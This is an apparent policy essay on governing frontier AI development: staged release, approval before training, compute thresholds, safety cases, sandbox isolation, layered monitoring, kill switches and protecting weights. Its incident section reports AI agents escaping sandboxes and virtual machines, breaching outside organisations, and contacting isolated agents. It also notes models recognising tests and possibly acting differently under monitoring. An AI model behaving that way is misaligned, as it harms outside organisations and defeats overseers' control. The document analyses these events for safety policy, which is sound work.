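Small trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a model causes a serious incident for one user in a million. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a release to 100 million would produce about 100 incidents. If the trial passes without an incident, the usual rule of dividing three by the number of users puts the upper limit on the incident rate at three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That rate would still allow 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. The calculation also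 assumes that the trial users resemble later ones. If the developer admits only vetted organisations, it screens out most of the people who would misuse the model, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about misuse.

Staging also misses harms that take years to appear or that depend on scale. And it works only if the developer is willing to stop, and stopping gets harder as more customers rely on the model. Setting stopping conditions before the first stage begins would help.

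Publishing the weights is the hardest step to do in stages. OpenAI tried in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing four sizes of the model, smallest first, between February and November. Each release provided evidence about the next, but the largest model was also the most capable, and OpenAI could not withdraw any of them. A hosted trial also provides evidence, though mostly about the model with its safeguards in place. Testing how the model behaves after further training, as Meta does, fills part of that gap. But a developer can't run a small trial of publishing the weights, because any recipient could post the files publicly.

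## Approval before a training run begins

A planned training run is easy to stop, but any argument against it has to rely on a forecast. If an outside authority had to approve the run first, the developer would carry the burden of proof from the start.

### What a developer would have to show

Under an approval system, the developer would declare the run, forecast what the model will be able to do, and show that its security and safeguards are ready. An authority would then allow the run, allow it with conditions, or refuse it.

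Declaring the run is the easy part, because its size follows from the hardware:

training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days. The chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in total, and pass 10^26, the threshold Meta uses, after about 29 days. An inspector who can count the chips and read the electricity meter can roughly check the developer's declaration without learning how the model works.

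Scaling laws predict a model's average error well but its particular abilities poorly. An authority would therefore do better to ask the developer for a range of possible abilities, including the most dangerous one the developer considers plausible.

Readiness can be checked before a run begins because it concerns things that already exist. An inspector can find out who will have access to the weights, whether the training environment has a route to the internet, and who can stop the run and on what grounds. Testers can attack the computing cluster, or run an older model in the new environment to see whether the monitoring works.

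The authority could then attach conditions, such as a cap on computation or a requirement to return if the plan grows. Anthropic already has an internal version of this process. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's plans, lists risk assessments before more powerful training runs, with sign-off from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. An approval system would require sign-off from outside the company.

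### From licences to a power to block

The idea dates from 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. In July *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a fuller scheme, with safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences to deploy a model or even to develop one. Most of the suggested standards still applied around deployment, such as a risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release.

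In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he now wants to slow down. His argument fits the theory of option value, which holds that waiting is worth little unless it produces information.

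His company's requests to government also moved to an earlier stage during 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposed a government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, and the power to block now extends to training. A Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), summarises all five:

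- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models, and the authorities can block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
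- A much more capable new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps improve the next generation.
- An agency can block the training or deployment of models that reach a set level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that complied would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

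A power to block a training run differs from a licence in that the run goes ahead unless the agency objects, rather than waiting for its approval. An understaffed agency would therefore delay everyone under a licensing system but hardly anyone under a blocking system. A duty to assess risks when training starts does not by itself make the run wait for an answer, so a law giving an agency the power to block would need to set a review period.

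The fifth principle is also harder to apply before training, because an agency would have only a forecast to compare with its capability threshold.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, may help with this. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman think that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

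They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of prediction error, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had published perplexity values eight days earlier. Perplexity is close to the quantity that scaling laws forecast, so it is unusually suitable for decisions made before training. The formula from the previous section can illustrate this with invented constants, E = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A developer whose present model has an average error of 0.78 plans a run with four times the computation. The part of the error above E falls from 0.28 to 0.28 × 4^(−0.1), or about 0.24, so the new model should score about 0.74. If the authority had drawn a line at 0.75, it and the developer would know before the run that the model would probably cross it.

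According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki concedes that this measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. An authority could avoid that problem by measuring perplexity on its own secret sample of text, but the result would still not reflect the gains from reasoning.

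The proposals differ most over who decides. Altman and Brockman want shared standards among developers but do not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants legislation because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. He has nevertheless welcomed the publication of the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

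### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic has tried a voluntary version. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, so it could better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continued. The company says it will wait longer if the safeguards are still not good enough in January.

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

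Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post making that charge. Outsiders can't settle it, but the timing counts somewhat against the critics. Anthropic had already disclosed the postponement in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and given the protection of its weights as the reason. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports this, along with the company's warning to investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Inventing a reason would be risky, because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

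The listing in November still raised about $81 billion, so investors evidently did not think a delay of this length was ruinous. A longer delay that competitors did not share might worry them more.

The delay probably did little to slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Research continued during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. This is a weak result if the goal was to slow AI down, but it matters less if the goal was to have security in place before there was a model to steal.

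Anthropic has weakened its written promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set numbered safety levels, with stronger safeguards for more capable models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the company promised to define the thresholds and warning signs for each level before it trained models at the level below. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without having published the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old commitment.

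In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In February Anthropic gave up a general promise to stop, and later in the year it chose to wait anyway. The postponement shows more convincingly than the pledge did that the company will make real sacrifices for safety. But outsiders could hold Anthropic to the condition in its pledge, whereas the decision to wait was entirely its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

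Competition explains much of this. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). A rule that binds competing developers would remove that excuse among them.

### Compute thresholds and their decay

An approval system needs a rule for which training runs it covers, and a compute threshold is the only common test that works before training begins. The developer has to buy or reserve the chips first, so it cannot plausibly claim that it crossed the threshold by surprise.

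The trouble is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the trend continued, the computation needed after t months would be:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 10^27 operations, and let C(t) be the number of operations needed to produce the same ability after time t. Setting C(t) equal to a threshold and solving for t gives the time until a developer could produce that ability without crossing the threshold.

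| Threshold | Time until the ability needs less, at eight months per halving | With halving every 5 to 14 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | about 27 months | 17 to 47 months |
| 10^25 | about 53 months | 33 to 93 months |

A lower threshold therefore lasts longer, but it also covers more harmless runs. Hot Air objects that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^25, when the largest current models use about 10^27 and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. This is a fair objection to calling such models "frontier", but it is less convincing as an objection to the threshold itself, because one that covered only the largest runs would soon miss models that reach the same abilities with less compute.

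Adding a financial threshold to the computation threshold can exempt smaller developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June framework, under which the duties apply only if a developer trains above 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computation threshold with tests of models' abilities, since Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computation.

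Training computation is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability, because developers get a growing share of that ability from RL and other work after pre-training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training on a smaller base model. On that estimate, an authority that ranked the two by computation would have examined the weaker model more closely.

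Counting later training towards the total, as Meta does, helps only partly. A developer could finish pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations without approval and cross 10^26 during RL, when the weights already exist. The law could prevent this by applying to the planned total and requiring a new declaration whenever the plan changes. It could not easily cover a small model that learns from a larger one's answers, because the computation that produced those answers belongs to someone else's run.

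### Why intervene this early

Before training, there are no weights to steal, no model to misuse, and no customers who depend on it. A reviewer who objects after training faces a company that has already spent heavily on the model and wants to earn the money back.

Security is the strongest reason to require approval before a run begins, because it has to be in place from the first snapshots, and fixing the cluster later won't recover stolen weights. Amodei said that the number of flaws Anthropic found was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, other developers that keep to schedule may be starting large runs on systems with thousands of unfixed flaws. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests a law that would make companies fix their vulnerability to theft by China before they train more powerful models. He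 thinks security is one of the few subjects both American parties might agree on, while the president would probably veto a strong general AI law.

The weakness of early approval is that no one knows much about a model before it is trained. If ten of 100 planned runs would produce a dangerous model, a forecast that identifies eight of the ten and wrongly flags 40% of the safe runs would flag 44 in total. An authority that refused every flagged run would block 36 safe runs, about 82% of its refusals, and approve two dangerous ones.

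That is a good argument against refusing runs on a forecast alone, but a much weaker one against checking readiness, because the authority can check whether the cluster is secure even when it can't predict what the model will do. The two missed runs are a reason to require basic security and containment for every run above the threshold, with stricter conditions for the 44.

Refusing a training run also gives up the model's benefits, not just its dangerous uses. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, the kind of loss that no later approval can undo. But as Rodriguez notes, developers could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could go on using today's. The loss is the added benefit of the next model over the present one, for as long as the refusal lasts. An authority that refuses because security is poor should state what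 would change its decision, so that the refusal is only a delay.

### Foreign developers and incumbents

Hot Air argues that an American law would be pointless because it would not bind Chinese labs, and cites a Chinese open-weight model that is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind overall, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and reuse methods proven by American labs, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computation or the use of AI in research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

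These are estimates of the effects of untried policies, and they support delays of months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of training. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties don't trust one another.

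The complaint that the rules favor incumbents is harder to dismiss. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. The revenue and spending test would protect a small start-up, but a growing challenger that reached the threshold would have to build the kind of compliance department its rivals already have. Hot Air adds that the outside evaluators come from the same small circle as Anthropic's founders and funders. It goes too far in treating the evaluators as Anthropic's agents, but a law that licenses private testers would have to bar them from taking money from the companies they test.

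Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that an intervention should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, have few downsides if the feared risks never appear, and avoid creating an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. A readiness check with published criteria and a fixed deadline meets these conditions fairly well, unlike an open-ended licence that an official can withhold on general grounds.

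Whichever form it takes, the review would depend on documents that the developer writes. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic has its own policy and wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law. Lifland agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block runs, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests.

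He would rather limit the computation that companies devote to AI research, while Amodei prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. An inspector can enforce a cap by counting chips, without judging anyone's safety argument. But a cap restricts careful and careless developers equally, and it gives neither a reason to fix their security before training starts.

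## Limits and evidence during training

Once a training run is under way, the developer can test the model and no longer has to rely on forecasts alone. But during reinforcement learning, the model also runs code and uses browsers and other software while its developers are still teaching it what it may and may not do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training".

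Testing can increase the risk. To measure how well a model can break into computers, testers need it to try rather than refuse, so they may run it without its usual safeguards and rely on the sandbox to contain it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI models ran without the usual guardrails because, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains, the company had meant them to stay in a sandbox. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion itself. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that case and the similar ones that other developers then disclosed.

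| Developer | Setting | When it happened | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | cybersecurity tests | July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | tests, three organisations breached | from April | staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs and disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| Meta | cybersecurity tests by an outside firm, one company breached | disclosed on 5 August | Meta's announcement |
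| Google | cybersecurity tests, three companies breached | May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI | training run, an outside chatbot reached | 20 September | OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 12 minutes |

In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April, so Anthropic took up to about three months to find its breaches.

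The September case was the only one of these that happened during training, and OpenAI detected it much faster than the others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), the model received its first answer from an outside chatbot at 9:50, the monitor raised its highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. But the run continued until 12:34, when OpenAI stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion over whether it should have stopped at all.

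The wider totals are harder to interpret. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro also mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, but doesn't say whether the agent was in training, under test or doing practical work, so the case is weak evidence about any one stage. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

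### Tests on snapshots

Developers can test snapshots at intervals during a run and stop if a dangerous ability or habit appears. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for frontier RL add a check for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block the run. They also advise against letting automated graders see the model's written reasoning, The Indian Express reports. If the reward depended on that reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the people monitoring the model would lose useful evidence.

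Snapshot tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single test run, the rate was three in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of showing a breach. For a 95% chance, the testers would have needed about 141,000 runs. The true rate also depended on mistakes in setting up the tests, so nobody can apply it directly to another model or laboratory. But these figures show why a clean test result can't replace isolation and monitoring.

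### Isolation from the internet

After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, authentication and measurement services. It then had its own agents attack the training environment. They found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reports.

OpenAI has cut off live internet access for frontier training. Agents can still practise with browsers and code, but they browse a stored copy of web pages, which the company calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the attacking agents nevertheless escaped from some of the virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and found a way for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and now checks for models trying to collaborate.

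The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. Finding new flaws is useful, but it also suggests that others remain. A standard estimate, which assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, is:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found inside × flaws found outside) ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose a company's own team finds 40 flaws and outsiders find 10, of which 8 are already on the company's list. The estimated total is 50, and the two teams together have found 42, so about eight remain. If only two were already on the list, the estimate would be 200, with 152 still unknown. An outside search is therefore better evidence of how secure the system is if the company also publishes how many of the outsiders' findings it already knew about.

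Isolation makes training less realistic. Released agents work on the live web, and a model that learns to tell the live web from a stored copy has another clue that it is in training. OpenAI says it will allow wider access once its safeguards justify it, but has not explained what would be enough.

### Monitoring

According to Business Today, OpenAI monitors all its frontier RL runs and evaluations in several layers. Classifiers look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record before deciding whether to call a person.

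Monitoring needs more than one layer because almost everything a model does in training is harmless. Suppose a run produces a million attempts a day, of which 100 contain a serious violation. A classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 95 real alerts and 10,000 false ones. If a second layer keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people receive about 190 alerts a day, about half of them real, and about ten violations are missed.

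OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If that inference were half of a run's total compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the whole run. This is a modest overhead if the alerts lead to action.

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, after it knew what the agents had done. A new incident may look different, and agents could behave differently if they knew about the monitor.

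### A safety case before the run continues

In its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers the alignment training, the isolation and the monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses and estimating the risk separately, and the team running the training has to respond. Reviewers such as the head of safety and the chief scientist then decide whether the run continues, and each can veto it.

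The veto is stricter than OpenAI's older procedure, in which an advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership may reject them. It also makes delay easier, because one doubtful reviewer can cause it. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

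British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation and other dangerous industries also use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term but leave out most of the method. Engineers in the older industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. In most of the AI literature, researchers instead argue, once a model is finished, that testers have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because the test planes did not crash.

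They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork approving what the company already wanted to do. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher they cite, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

Existing work answers part of the criticism. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already covered decisions to develop a model, including its training, and to deploy it. OpenAI's guidelines extend the safety argument to the training run itself and allow new evidence to reopen it, and the dissent report makes someone responsible for disagreeing. But the guidelines apply only to RL, and Feakins and colleagues criticise this kind of division because choices made in pre-training affect what happens later.

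Researchers at Anthropic accept that nobody can probably guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. They think that a safety case should still be a clear argument that others can check, and ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That limit is the hardest part to supply. Suppose a model must defeat three safeguards to cause harm outside, and each fails in one run in 100. The probability that all three fail is roughly:

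P ≈ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + c

Here c is the probability that a single cause defeats all three safeguards at once. If c is zero, P is one in a million. If c is one in 1,000, P is about one in 1,000, however good the separate safeguards are. In the September run, both the network isolation and the automatic stop failed.

Nuclear engineers can use decades of experience with similar reactors to estimate shared causes of failure. An AI developer has less evidence to rely on, because a more capable model may find one way to defeat several safeguards, and OpenAI says that each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. For now, a safety case can show which controls a training run depends on and what would make them inadequate, but it cannot support a claim that the danger is one in a million. A safety case is still worth requiring, because a developer that cannot name a run's safeguards and what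 would defeat them should not continue the run.

The outside assessors will at least be able to check some of the claims. METR is to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and another firm, Goodfire, analyses models during training.

### Rules that stop deployment and rules that stop development

A rule against releasing an unsafe model would not have prevented any of the incidents in the table, because they all happened in training or testing. OpenAI has treated deployment and further training as separate decisions since the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the separate thresholds for each.

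OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the two current capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as by making known kinds of cyberattack easier. It calls for safeguards before deployment and suitable security controls during development. A Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so the full safeguards apply during development too.

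OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September, more than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the rating came too late to help. The rating also measures what a model can do, but the danger in training depends on the model's tools, surroundings and alignment as well. OpenAI's August monitoring rule has a better trigger, because it applies to all RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, whether or not they have been rated Critical.

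Neither level is a ban. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, yet released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The limits therefore depend on when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High standard as too vague to show how much assurance is enough. The Critical standard uses the same wording, so the decision to continue training is subject to the same weakness.

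METR compared the safety policies that 12 AI companies had published as of December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development. The count is now out of date, since Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause and Meta has replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations".

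### What a halt can undo

OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered RL on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, the company strengthened and attacked its research environments. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence about alignment and safeguards, Help Net Security reports. The delay was useful because this work could change the decision. But the pause did not reveal every weakness, and in September a model in training still got past the network isolation.

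The second pause was wider, covering training, evaluation and other use with tools for the most capable models. It ended after 11 days, and RL and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has acknowledged that tighter security has caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, but it has not published a figure for either pause.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which lets a person or a monitor stop a research job within 35 seconds. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks whether the job still has permission. The job's program cannot ignore an order to stop, and if Control Room fails, the software refuses every request until Control Room works again. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of false alarms that have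 stopped a job.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If the person who acknowledged the September alert at 10:05 had immediately stopped the run through Control Room, it would have ended by 10:06, about 16 minutes after the first outside answer. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody responds to a priority alert in time, but this might not have helped, because somebody responded within three minutes. A deadline for the decision matters more. Under OpenAI's August rule, a team is expected to pause the activity if it cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The run should therefore have stopped by about 10:32, but it continued for another two hours.

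A halt can undo changes to the model, because the developer can return to a snapshot from before the problem. Suppose it saves snapshots at intervals of s, and a harmful habit appears at a random moment and is discovered after a delay of d. The training it loses by going back is, on average:

lost training = s/2 + d

If a developer saves snapshots daily and detects an unwanted habit three hours after it begins, rolling back loses about 15 hours of training on average. If detection takes three months, the developer may have to discard most of the run. These estimates hold only if the developer can tell when the habit began. o3's references to being tested increased gradually during RL, so the last snapshot before the first visible incident may already contain the habit.

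Going back to a snapshot does not undo harm to outsiders. Hugging Face still has to repair its systems and replace any credentials the agents took, and information that has left a sandbox cannot be taken back. The September run seems to have done little harm, but that was partly luck, since the same gap might have led somewhere more sensitive than a chatbot. The developer bears most of the burden of a pause, but much of the harm from pausing late falls on other organisations that never agreed to take part in the test. This is a reason to require strong isolation before a run starts and to stop the run on suspicion, even though many alerts will prove false.

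Frequent snapshots reduce the amount of training lost when a developer stops a run, but they also leave the developer with more copies of the model to protect from theft.

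## Protecting the weights from theft once they exist

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off, and the thief can remove its safeguards by training it further. Theft is therefore like an open release that the developer did not choose, except that fewer people have the weights, and the public and perhaps even the developer do not know about the theft.

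A model is worth stealing as soon as its developer saves the first useful snapshot, often months before release. A snapshot from the end of pre-training is less capable than the finished model, but it has had little or no safety training, so a thief has fewer safeguards to remove.

Suppose thieves have a 3% chance each month of stealing the weights under weak security and a 0.5% chance under strong security. If the developer strengthens its security only at release, four months after the first useful snapshot, the chance of theft before release is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11%, which is about twice the 6% chance over the year after release.

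Security good enough for the finished model has to be in place by the time training ends. A secure computing cluster takes a long time to build, so the work has to start before training does. Anthropic postponed its pre-training partly for this reason.

Weak security also undermines the case for holding weights back. In the worked example on publishing weights, waiting for news was worth 9 and publishing at once was worth 5, assuming that nobody stole the weights in the meantime. Let q be the chance of theft, and let s be the harm a thief would do with a dangerous model, as a share of the harm from publishing it. Waiting is then worth:

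9 − 15qs

If theft does as much harm as publication (s = 1), waiting beats publishing only if q is below 4/15, or about 27%. Above that, waiting leaves too much of the risk in place to justify giving up the benefits of release.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for weight security. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies.

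| Level | What the system should usually stop | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateur attempts | hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | opportunistic attempts by professionals | individual professional hackers, or capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders | leading criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
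| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a leading state that puts exceptional resources into one target |

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires them to use software that hinders copying. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND also expects an SL4 company to vet its investors and sometimes test its employees' integrity.

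Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps protect the weights because they are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a hosted service that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly four megabytes of text a second, so its normal traffic adds up to the size of the weights in about six days. A strict limit therefore suits a model under test much better than a popular product.

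The security level a model needs can also rise over time. In April 2026, Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights had risen significantly because the company's Mythos model was good at finding security flaws. The creators of RAND's scale, writing for IFP, a Washington think tank, add that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Security that could stop criminal groups when training began might therefore not stop them by the time the model is released.

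### Where developers stand

Developers do not publicly state their levels on this scale, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this does not even meet SL2.

Anthropic has disclosed more than most developers about protecting its weights. Its head of security, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file". In spring 2025, the company said that if tests showed a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, it would add new protections before releasing the model, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards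 for its AI models*. But the weights already exist by the time testers discover the ability, so they could be stolen before the new protections are in place.

In its security standard of May 2025, Anthropic promised to make models at its third safety level "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams, so the standard is close to RAND's SL3. But an update on 14 May excluded sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that the company had promised to withstand espionage teams at its cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and probably could not. Someone at Anthropic replied that the promise covered partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The dispute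 depends largely on who counts as an insider, and outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's arrangements with the cloud companies. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

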